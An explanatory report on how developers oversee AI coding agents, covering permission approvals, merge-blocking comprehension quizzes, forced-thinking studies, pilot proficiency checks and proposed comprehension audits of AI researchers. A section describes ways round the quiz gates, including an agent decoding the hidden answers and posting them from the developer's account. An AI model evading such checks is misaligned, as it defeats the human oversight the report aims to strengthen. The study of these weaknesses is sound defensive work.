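Developers often decide in advance how much attention a piece of work deserves. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, described how they supervise coding agents. They rarely watched an agent work. Many put their effort into the plan, broke the job into small pieces and reviewed the result afterwards, often by skimming. One developer read every line of code that other teams would depend on, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

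Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 about permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on handling requests, 48 percent said they read them carefully, 34 percent skimmed and 21 percent approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). Three-quarters looked more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver, described having the agent generate the code, then testing it and shipping it without reading it.

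People are not good judges of their own attention, as the confidence ratings showed. In another part of the same survey, 70 percent said they paid close attention to permissions. But the accounts suggest that a quick approval can be a reasonable choice, for example when the agent works in an isolated environment and the user can undo the change. An agent that measured only how fast the user approved changes could not tell this choice from a lapse in attention.

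Salerno and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake. Some proposed permission systems learn from a user's past decisions which requests to approve for her. If she clicked "allow" forty times because she was tired or running late, such a system would wrongly count those approvals as her preferences.

### What happens to reading time once it counts

People in these studies had little reason to make their reviews look slower than they were. Users would have more reason to do so if an agent scored their reading time. A simple case shows how Goodhart's law could then make a useful measure worthless.

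Suppose that 100 developers review the same change. Forty read it carefully, and 30 of them take more than eight minutes. The other 60 barely read it, but ten of them also take more than eight minutes because they answer email with the review open. Of the 40 long reviews, 30 come from careful readers, so a long review is a fairly good sign of care. If the agent then starts rejecting any approval that arrives in under eight minutes, everyone waits. All 100 reviews are now long, but only 40 come from careful readers, so a long review no longer helps the agent tell who read the change carefully.

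The rule could still be worthwhile if waiting led some of the 60 to start reading. Medicine has a similar rule for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel while slowly withdrawing a camera. Professional societies recommend taking at least six minutes to withdraw it. According to the review *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*, one analysis linked each extra minute to a 3.6 percent increase in the rate at which doctors find precancerous growths. NEJM Clinician asked whether longer times improve detection or are only markers of a more thorough examination. If thorough doctors are slow because they look behind every fold, ordering a hurried colleague to take six minutes may lengthen the examination without improving detection. There is some reason to doubt that enforced waiting helps in visual searches, since Becker and colleagues listed it among the remedies that failed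 to cure the low-prevalence effect.

Other signals are just as easy to fake. A reviewer can write "looks good" on five lines if the employer counts comments, or press the space bar if it tracks typing. Heart rate is harder to control, but it did not indicate which reviewers caught the errors.

Keeping the measure secret delays the problem. Hutchison and colleagues did not tell their students about the wrong suggestions, because telling them would have defeated the purpose. An ethics board approved the deception for a single class. A company that monitors its developers every day could not keep the measure secret for long, and the law limits how employers may monitor workers.

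The consequences of a short reading time matter more than whether the measurement is secret. If the user loses a permission or her reading time is reported to her manager, she will learn to wait before responding. If the agent only asks her one question about a risky command, she loses little by reading at her natural speed, and the agent can base its decision on her answer. Even then, it should compare her with her own usual pace on similar work, and it should never treat a long silence as proof that she has stopped reading.

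## Quizzes that block AI-written code until the user understands it

Two tools for GitHub use a language model to write multiple-choice questions about a pull request, and they block the merge, the step that adds the new code to the project, until someone passes. A developer's answers might show whether she understood the change, which reading time can't show.

*PR Quiz*, released in July 2025, tests the reviewer. Its developer, dkamm, says the quiz starts when she approves the pull request. By default she has ten minutes and three attempts, and a change of fewer than 100 lines gets no quiz.

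Commit Comprehension Gate quizzes the person who submitted the change. In *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*, IslandBytes says that Claude writes three questions from the changed lines and posts them as a comment. All three answers must be right, and only the person who opened the pull request can give them. That restriction would need to change for agents that open pull requests under their own accounts, because only the agent could then answer. Claude writes new questions when the code changes, and quizzing someone on a typical pull request costs five to ten cents.

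The author can retry as often as she likes, which weakens the test. If each of the three questions has four options, a random guess at all of them has a 1 in 64 chance of passing. Limited to three attempts, she would pass less than 5 percent of the time by guessing a different combination each time, but unlimited retries guarantee that she can eventually pass.

### A question that requires reading the code

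Suppose that the agent moving the online shop to a new database submits this change:

```python
copied = copy_customers(old_db, new_db)
if copied > 0:
    old_db.delete_table("customers")
```

The first line copies the customers and stores the number copied. The other two delete the old table if that number is above zero.

A weak question would be "What does `copy_customers` do?", with the correct option "It copies customers from the old database to the new one". The developer can choose that option just by matching it to the function's name. A better question describes a situation: "The old table holds 10,000 customers. The connection fails after 4,000, and `copy_customers` returns 4,000. What happens to the old table?" To answer, she has to work out what the condition on the second line does when the number is 4,000, and she finds that the code deletes the table, along with the only record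 of 6,000 customers.

She could still pass the quiz and merge the error, because she may correctly answer that the code deletes the table without considering whether it should. By default, PR Quiz would not generate a quiz for this change, because it is only three lines long.

Models often write poor quiz questions. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), instructors on data science courses typically had to generate at least 15 questions to get five good ones. Some of the rejected questions gave away the answer in their phrasing, and others had no correct option. No instructor screens out such questions before a user takes a merge quiz.

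Better questions take preparation. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had a model write questions about code that students had just submitted. Some questions asked the students to recognise their own code. Two other students who had not seen the code answered 12 of these and got 38 percent right, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the phrasing did not give the answers away. For questions about what the code did, the researchers wrote 12 templates and had an engineer review them before the model filled them in.

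### The VibeCheck experiment

VibeCheck asks for an explanation in the user's own words, which is harder to guess than a multiple-choice answer. Sankaranarayanan (2026), who developed it, tested it on 78 novices in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*. Two-thirds were students and the rest had recently finished coding bootcamps. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the framework they had to use. Of the three groups of 26, one worked without AI, one used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and one used the same model but had to explain its code before adding it.

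Participants had 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses without timetable clashes. When someone in the explanation group tried to insert AI-written code, VibeCheck blocked it and prompted her to explain its logic and how it handled "state updates". State is the data a program holds at a given moment, such as the courses chosen so far. GPT-4o, a model from a different company, graded her explanation.

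| Grade | What the explanation does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the code or is irrelevant | Blocked |
| 2 | Identifies one relevant feature without connecting it to anything | Blocked |
| 3 | Explains how the parts interact and why the code works | Accepted |
| 4 | Begins to consider unusual cases, possible bugs or limitations | Accepted |
| 5 | Covers unusual cases and wider design, and applies the idea elsewhere | Accepted |

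After a failing grade, GPT-4o asked two or three guiding questions and the participant tried again. Participants had to explain code 6.6 times on average and needed 2.4 attempts each time. In 62 percent of the rejected explanations, they repeated the prompt or variable names without explaining cause and effect.

For the last 30 minutes, Sankaranarayanan switched off the AI for everyone and inserted a bug into each program. The bug made the program show a course in the timetable before the server confirmed that the student had joined it. If the server failed, the course stayed on screen until the page reloaded.

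| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | AI with required explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on 12 automatic tests of the program | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average time on the first task | 88.4 minutes | 48.2 minutes | 64.6 minutes |
| Repaired the bug without AI | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The explanation group took about 16 minutes (a third) longer than the unrestricted group, but still finished well before the group without AI. Its members then repaired the bug almost as often as people who had written all their own code. Their 38-point advantage over the unrestricted group is imprecise because the groups were small, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 63 points.

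A bigger problem is that VibeCheck's questions had prepared the explanation group for this particular bug. They repeatedly covered how the code handled state updates, and the bug was in a state update. The sample explanation for a grade of 3 describes the keyword that Sankaranarayanan later removed. The experiment therefore shows that people can repair an aspect of their code soon after explaining it, but not that they could repair a bug somewhere else.

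VibeCheck's guiding questions also partly serve as tutoring. IslandBytes describes no such help for developers who answer wrongly, so Commit Comprehension Gate may teach them less. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the interruption itself could have contributed to the result, since the study had no group that had to pause but not explain anything.

The six people in the unrestricted group who repaired the bug had voluntarily asked Claude to explain its code 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for those who failed. They may have been more curious or more skilled, but a required explanation probably adds little for someone who already asks.

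### Learning the code and catching its errors

There is fairly good evidence that quizzes help people learn. The results of VibeCheck's repair task support this, and the data science students scored better after practising with model-written questions selected by their instructors than after no practice. These results don't establish whether quizzes slow the loss of skill over months.

A comprehension score also provides information that working code doesn't. Balepur and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a browser game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users built more accurate games faster but understood them much less well. The accuracy of a student's game barely predicted her comprehension score. Students with higher comprehension scores did better when they later had to extend their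 game without the agent, even after the researchers controlled for the original game's accuracy.

There is much less evidence that a quiz catches errors. In the VibeCheck study, participants who explained Claude's code produced programs that passed slightly fewer tests than the unrestricted group's, though the difference could be due to chance. Both groups also scored so high that there was little left to fix. Neither dkamm nor IslandBytes reports how many bugs a merge quiz stops.

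Research on forced thinking offers indirect evidence. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements but identified the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. In some designs, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three other designs forced them to think first by making them answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

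| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When people were forced to think, the share who found the right ingredient despite bad advice more than tripled, but they still did far worse than people who had no AI. Their overall results hardly changed, which implies that they did slightly worse when the advice was good.

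People also rated the forced designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for the immediate ones. Buçinca and colleagues found that the less people liked and trusted a design, the better they did when the AI was wrong. They also reported that people who enjoy effortful thinking improved more than others at choosing both the right ingredient and its best replacement, but the two groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient alone.

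Later results are mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a quiz on an agent's work. In the study, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task along with its draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort, but participants found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed. Combining the two kinds of question brought no further benefit and may have done harm. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, showing people only part of the AI's explanation also reduced their reliance on incorrect suggestions.

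Other attempts to make people think before accepting an AI's advice failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forced-thinking designs did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year students, over a third of them students, classify heart sounds with an AI that became steadily less reliable. Half of the participants had to decide before seeing the AI's advice. In the last round, when the AI was always wrong, those who decided first got 52 percent right, compared with 65 percent for the others.

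People who decided before seeing the advice still made first judgements about as accurate as at the start, but they then switched from right answers to the AI's wrong ones. Only six of the 48 reported noticing the decline without being asked about it directly. A developer could similarly work out that the code deletes 6,000 customers and then assume the agent had a good reason.

### Letting another AI take the quiz

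The most obvious objection is that the developer can paste the questions into a chatbot. Several people raised this objection when dkamm announced PR Quiz in *Show HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, and one predicted that the forum would soon feature a tool for answering the quizzes. Another commenter pointed out that a developer could submit a change that removes the quiz. A project can prevent that by requiring a person to review any change to its automation settings.

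Commit Comprehension Gate is even easier to cheat. It hides the answers in the same comment as the questions, in an encoding that anyone can reverse without a password, so an agent that can read the comment's source could find them. The gate checks which account posted the answers, but an agent with access to the developer's account could post them for her.

VibeCheck blocked attempts to insert code without an explanation, but Sankaranarayanan describes nothing that would have stopped participants from asking Claude to write the explanation. Even without outside help, one participant passed with explanations that mostly repeated the code, then failed to repair the bug.

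A short time limit helps only if the user also loses access to the AI. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), participants had two to three minutes to answer four questions about code they could still see, but they could no longer use the AI tool. The limit discouraged them from putting off reading the code until the quiz. PR Quiz allows ten minutes, which is plenty of time to consult a chatbot.

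Follow-up questions are harder to prepare for. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), an AI examiner questions students about their own programs. It grades their understanding and separately rates its confidence that they wrote the code. One student could not explain a command that ends a loop, said the loop kept running, and then asked for a different question. Nobody expects an agent's user to have written the code, so only the understanding grade would matter. The user could still pass each question to a chatbot unless someone watched her.

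Someone who takes the quiz for her own benefit has no reason to cheat. PR Quiz can serve this purpose, since dkamm presents it partly as a way for reviewers to test themselves. But dkamm also expected that companies would love to track reviewers' scores, and reviewers have a reason to cheat if their managers see the scores.

### When the question writer makes the same mistake

The model that writes the quiz may make the same mistake about the code as the model that wrote it. Suppose both models treat `copied > 0` as proof that every customer has been copied. The quiz might then include a question about what happens if the copy is incomplete, with "The old table stays" marked as correct. A developer who reads the code properly would fail. With unlimited retries, she would eventually find the answer marked correct and merge the faulty code.

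Tests written by a model can treat a bug as correct behaviour. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) inserted faults into changes from three software projects and had a model write tests for the faulty code. Between 8 and 17 percent of the tests treated the fault as correct, and only 2.4 to 4.8 percent revealed it. The model was aiming for tests that the existing code would pass, which encouraged this result. A model writing a quiz has a different goal, but it also derives the right answers from the code, so it could make the same mistake.

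Free-text answers add the risk of wrong grades. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), about 7 percent of a model's feedback on statistics exams contained errors. The paper's figures imply an error rate of 2.6 percent for correct answers and 11 percent for incorrect ones, so a developer who understood the code would occasionally have to dispute a wrong grade.

Having the quiz written by a different model from the one that wrote the code should help somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by a model. One review by that model and one by a different model together found 57 percent of the errors, compared with 43 percent for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by the different model did nearly as well, so the gain may have come from its greater ability. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*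 (2026), five models reviewed 150 code samples, and none of the models found anything in 19 of the samples.

The question writer also needs to know what the code is supposed to do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) found that AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the planted bugs, depending on how much specialist knowledge a bug required. A model given the rule "never delete the old table until the new one contains every customer" could write a question about whether the change obeys it. PR Quiz uses only the changed code and the comments on it, and dkamm agreed that adding design documents and the rest of the project would improve its questions.

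A specification would also help with omissions. Suppose the shop keeps a separate list of customers who have refused marketing emails, and the agent forgets to copy it. No line of the change mentions the list, so a quiz based only on the change can't cover it. The developer could answer every question correctly and then send marketing emails to those customers. A quiz that also drew on the specification could include a question about where each required piece of data ends up.

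### What it costs experienced developers

In VibeCheck, 72 percent of the explanation group at first called the gate annoying or an obstacle, but 64 percent of those who repaired the bug said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the explanations could be extra work with no benefit for experienced developers.

Developers are also short of time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents produce. VibeCheck's explanations took roughly two minutes each, so a developer who merged 20 changes a day would spend about 40 minutes explaining them. Sankaranarayanan suggests asking less of users as they show more competence, but deciding how often to interrupt them is a problem for every kind of check.

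Some developers welcome the quizzes. One commenter on dkamm's post described a bug in code written by a colleague who had since been laid off. The two people who had approved the code still worked at the company, but neither could explain what it did. Another commenter would consider firing developers who often failed quizzes on their own changes, though that threat would give developers a strong reason to have a chatbot answer for them.

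Few users are likely to choose extra effort to understand their code. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the students who used an agent knew they understood less but still wanted one for new tasks, rating that preference 4.2 out of 5. One student who had used the chatbot asked why anyone should learn this when an AI can build it. That is a reasonable question about a browser game, but the shop owner needs someone who notices that `copied > 0` is the wrong condition.

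## Recurrent examinations for airline pilots and for AI researchers

A developer can pass a quiz on every change her agent makes and still lose, over a year or two, the ability to notice that a plan is missing a step. Cameras and approval timers will not detect a loss this slow. Airlines have a similar problem, because their pilots spend much of each flight supervising automation. US law requires these pilots to prove their skill again at fixed intervals.

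### What pilots must do to keep flying

An American airline may not use a pilot who has made fewer than three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly, according to eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, the government's online text of the rule. Landings in an approved simulator count. A pilot who falls short must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot, who is authorised to examine other pilots. One takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The check pilot can require further manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient.

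Three routine landings reveal little about how someone handles an emergency, so pilots also take proficiency checks. A captain must pass one every 12 months in the type of aircraft she flies, and every six months she must either pass a check or complete an approved simulator course (reproduced in LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*). The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) 2008 rules were less strict for other pilots, who needed a check or a simulated airline flight every 24 months, and a check or any simulator course every 12 months. A co-pilot could therefore meet the requirement through training alone.

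CustomsMobile's *Appendix F to Part 121* reproduces the public list of manoeuvres in the check and marks which ones a pilot may perform in a simulator. If a pilot fails a manoeuvre, the examiner may give her extra training during the check and have her repeat it. If she still doesn't pass, the airline can't use her as a pilot until she does.

### Steering lasts longer than navigation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of experience, in a NASA simulator. All were flying for US airlines, so they must have been meeting the rules on recurrent checks. Each flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (abandoning a landing and climbing away) with varying amounts of automation. A co-pilot working with the experimenters carried out orders but gave no advice.

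Most pilots could still steer well by hand. During the arrival, with the autopilot off and no display showing them how to move the controls, they left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities. They strayed from the assigned speed 15 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent with the autopilot on. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying this way.

The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of where they were. An airliner's flight management computer follows the route and moves to each new leg by itself. Without it, the pilots had to navigate by charts and radio beacons. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it, but seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed all three phases without a serious error.

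The researchers also disabled the warning system and introduced three instrument failures. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, so they would have passed an attention check. But when the altimeter failed, five pilots never looked at the other altimeters, and all five drifted from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

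Seven of the sixteen pilots said that their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures in the study no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training repeats a few familiar failures and so doesn't prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones. With so few pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the training.

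The study also does not establish that recurrent checks preserve manual skill, because it had no group of pilots who went without checks and no earlier scores for the same people. Steering may have survived because the checks rehearse it, or because well-learned physical skills last anyway. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe supports the second explanation. After four months without flying, pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and their sense of the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly.

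About every two minutes, a researcher asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). This may be because pilots who stop following the automation lose the skills it has taken over, or because people who are easily distracted are worse at these tasks.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

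*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether working with AI erodes skill. It covers four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The centres switched the software on or off by date, so doctors continued to do some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

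The doctors found at least one precancerous growth or cancer in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months after. Allowing for chance, the true drop could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

Much else changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that a heavier workload could explain the decline. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, though they might have changed their habits. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou,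 2025) adds that the researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera.

Another reason for caution is that with the software switched on, the doctors found a growth in 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than they had found alone a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would explain the result at least as well, since either would lower detection with and without the software.

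*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

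| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors show no clear loss, but the trial can't rule one out. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

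Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may be a temporary habit of relying on help. An examination could miss such a habit, because a doctor who knows she is being tested without AI may look harder that day and pass even if her ordinary unaided work has become careless. The Polish practice of switching the software off on some days is a better measure of ordinary work.

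Other studies give little sign of lasting damage. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study in which unaided detection did not decline over three years, though doctors may have been improving for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI performed better afterwards, but only six were assessed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

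### Skills that never form

The evidence from programming concerns people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment at Anthropic with 52 mostly junior engineers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The engineers completed two tasks with or without an AI assistant and then took a quiz.

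The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67, according to Anthropic, with the largest gap on questions about debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. In the AI group, people who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65 percent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40, InfoQ (2026) reports. But they chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The Decoder notes that people without AI ran into more errors, which apparently helped them understand how the library worked.

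The experiment lasted a single session, so it can't show what happens to an expert over two years. But an agent can easily use a library its user has never learned, leaving her no earlier skill to rely on. The novices who used AI freely in the VibeCheck study were in the same position when they had to fix a bug without AI.

In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed a much larger group, 10,419 competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025 on a practice site that doesn't enforce limits on AI. Yao linked their records to two contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns fit the idea that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising. The study was not an experiment, and elite competitors are unusual. Still, two programmers can submit equally good work with AI and differ greatly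 in what they can do alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the same point about companies' usage data, which records people using the skills they have but not whether they are forming new ones. It also cautions that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

### The case for examining AI researchers

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes oral examinations for the people who build the most advanced AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues think this volume will overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

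They then argue that scrutiny is already declining. In public AI projects on GitHub, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell between early 2024 and June 2026 to 36 percent of the earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes. Growth in the amount of code could explain this even if reviewers worked as hard as before. The typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code, so reviewers who wrote the same number of comments would leave about 35 percent as many per line. Each line would still get less attention, which is enough to support the argument. But the data come from open projects, and AI companies may work differently.

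The next step in the argument is that people who don't understand a piece of work can't catch its flaws, so their approval is meaningless. This is plausible, but nobody has tested how many flaws a comprehension audit would prevent, and there is little evidence that quizzes on single changes catch errors. Bodkin and colleagues add that a flaw in research code can end up in a trained model, where it is expensive to fix and may be impossible to detect. Safety rules that apply only when a company releases a model come too late to prevent this.

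Finally, they say that no published safety regime for advanced AI requires staff to show that they understand their work in order to continue it. Companies have proposed to pause if a model shows dangerous abilities, but not if its developers no longer understand their work. They conclude that someone should test this understanding and have the power to stop the work.

### How a comprehension audit would work

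Suppose a team directs agents to run hundreds of experiments and then changes how its company trains a model. Outside auditors, whose technical knowledge matches the staff's, study the code and records without telling the team. They then call the people responsible to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, with too little notice for them to cram. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or produce answers.

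The questions cover the design, how the code behaves, how decisions were made, the main findings and the analysis of results. The team passes if at least one member can answer adequately on every important point. Nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does, since the whole field understands that poorly. A team can also pass despite a mistaken scientific judgement, provided it understands what it did. In one fictional example, a team that took a shortcut under deadline pressure passes because it can explain what it put off.

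A team fails if its understanding has even one critical gap. The company must then pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. A team with a lesser gap passes conditionally, with a deadline. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

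Auditors would examine only a sample. If a share p of all contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 99 percent chance takes 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if 5 percent would. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they missed half, 17 audits would give about a 90 percent chance in the first case. A small number of audits can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but most individual pieces of work would go unexamined.

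### The objections

One objection is that AI could review the work instead. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate, so human understanding should remain a requirement until someone does. But nobody has shown human review to be adequate either, which weakens their reply. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, a classifier did far better than people. However, the people in that test weren't experts examining their own research. A company that relied on AI review would also need people who understood the reviewing system.

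Another concern is that teams will cram or cheat. Besides giving short notice, auditors can ask unexpected follow-up questions and look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it. These measures should stop a team from learning a month's experiments overnight. But because the standard is collective, a team could still make one member memorise everything while the others approve work they haven't read.

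Auditors may also be reluctant to fail a company that pays them or controls their access. Bodkin and colleagues want outside oversight of the auditors and, ideally, a legal rule that stops companies from choosing their own auditors. They acknowledge that competition will tempt companies to weaken voluntary audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise covers testing what staff understand.

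To avoid making scapegoats of researchers, the proposal forbids punishing individuals or lowering their performance ratings. This weakens Bodkin and colleagues' case for expecting audits to make people more careful, because they cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked automation more thoroughly. A delayed release may create enough pressure without personal consequences, but the experiment doesn't show that.

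No company has tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month trial of 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and seven hours per audit. Two auditors should agree on at least 90 percent of their ratings. Bodkin and colleagues admit that if the trial found no gaps, staff may understand their work or the audit may not be sensitive enough. The auditors could test the audit's sensitivity by also questioning a few people about work they had never seen, since a good audit should fail them.

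### What pilot checks have that audits lack

| | Pilot checks | Comprehension audits |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | A check pilot, who may work for the airline | An outside expert working inside the company |
| Syllabus | A published list of manoeuvres | Five topics, with questions chosen by the auditor |
| Consequence of failing | The pilot can't fly | Releases that depend on the work stop |

In principle, the AI audits have more independent examiners than the airline tests. Airlines can use their own staff as examiners, and CustomsMobile lists authorised company check pilots among those who may give a separate test of instrument flying. But the law imposes this system of examinations on every airline, while an AI company can currently refuse to let auditors in.

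Pilots have a clearer syllabus than AI researchers. Engine failures vary little from year to year, so examiners can agree on what a good response looks like. Every research project is different, and Bodkin and colleagues call their own grading rules immature. However, people can rehearse a fixed syllabus. If Casner and colleagues are right about why recurrent training didn't help pilots with strange instrument readings, the audits' open questions are a strength.

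An airline can replace a pilot who fails a check and keep the aircraft flying, whereas a researcher's failed audit stops the product. This gives managers a strong reason to care about their staff's understanding, and an equally strong reason to oppose the audits. A captain also knows she will face a check this year, while a researcher might never face an audit.

### Doing the work or judging it

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that the real test of human oversight is whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI, and compares this with pilots practising without the autopilot. Under Bodkin and colleagues' standard, researchers must explain and defend the work but needn't be able to reproduce it.

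The comparison with pilots supports testing people without AI when they may have to take over immediately. A developer can usually stop her agent before taking over, so she has less need to write the code herself. But if she must also restore the shop after a failed migration, her examination should include doing so without AI.

People who can do a task can't necessarily judge whether it was done correctly. Casner's pilots could steer by hand but struggled to work out which instrument was wrong, so a test of steering would have missed the more dangerous weakness. The gap between doing and judging may widen as AI improves. The World Economic Forum essay gives scores on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, of about 65 percent for human experts and 94 percent for the leading model. An expert performing at her usual level may be unable to tell which 6 percent of the model's answers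 are wrong.

For most users of agents, then, it is better to test how well they judge an agent's work. An examiner could give the developer two plans for moving the shop's data, one of which deletes the old table before anyone has compared the copies, and ask her to find the fault and explain what would happen. She should take the test without AI, since otherwise it would measure the assistant's ability rather than hers.

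The developer may still need to do some of the work herself to stay good at judging it, as Bainbridge argued of plant operators. The Trio experiment gives this some support, since people who had written the code without AI did better on the quiz, which tested whether they could read code and find its faults. A developer who moves a small database by hand every few months would have a better chance of noticing when her agent's plan leaves something out.

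## How often to check, and what the agent does when the user fails

A developer who passes an examination in March may still approve commands in April without reading them, so her agent also needs to check her while she works. Its designer has to decide how often the agent checks and what it does when she fails. Both decisions depend on how much the agent can learn about her from a single failure.

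### What one missed item reveals

Suppose that attentive users catch 90 percent of planted items, inattentive users catch 20 percent, and 10 percent of users are inattentive at any given moment. If 100 users each review one planted item, nine of the 90 attentive users and eight of the ten inattentive users miss it. One miss therefore raises the probability that a user is inattentive from 10 percent to 47 percent (eight of 17), but the user is still slightly more likely to be attentive.

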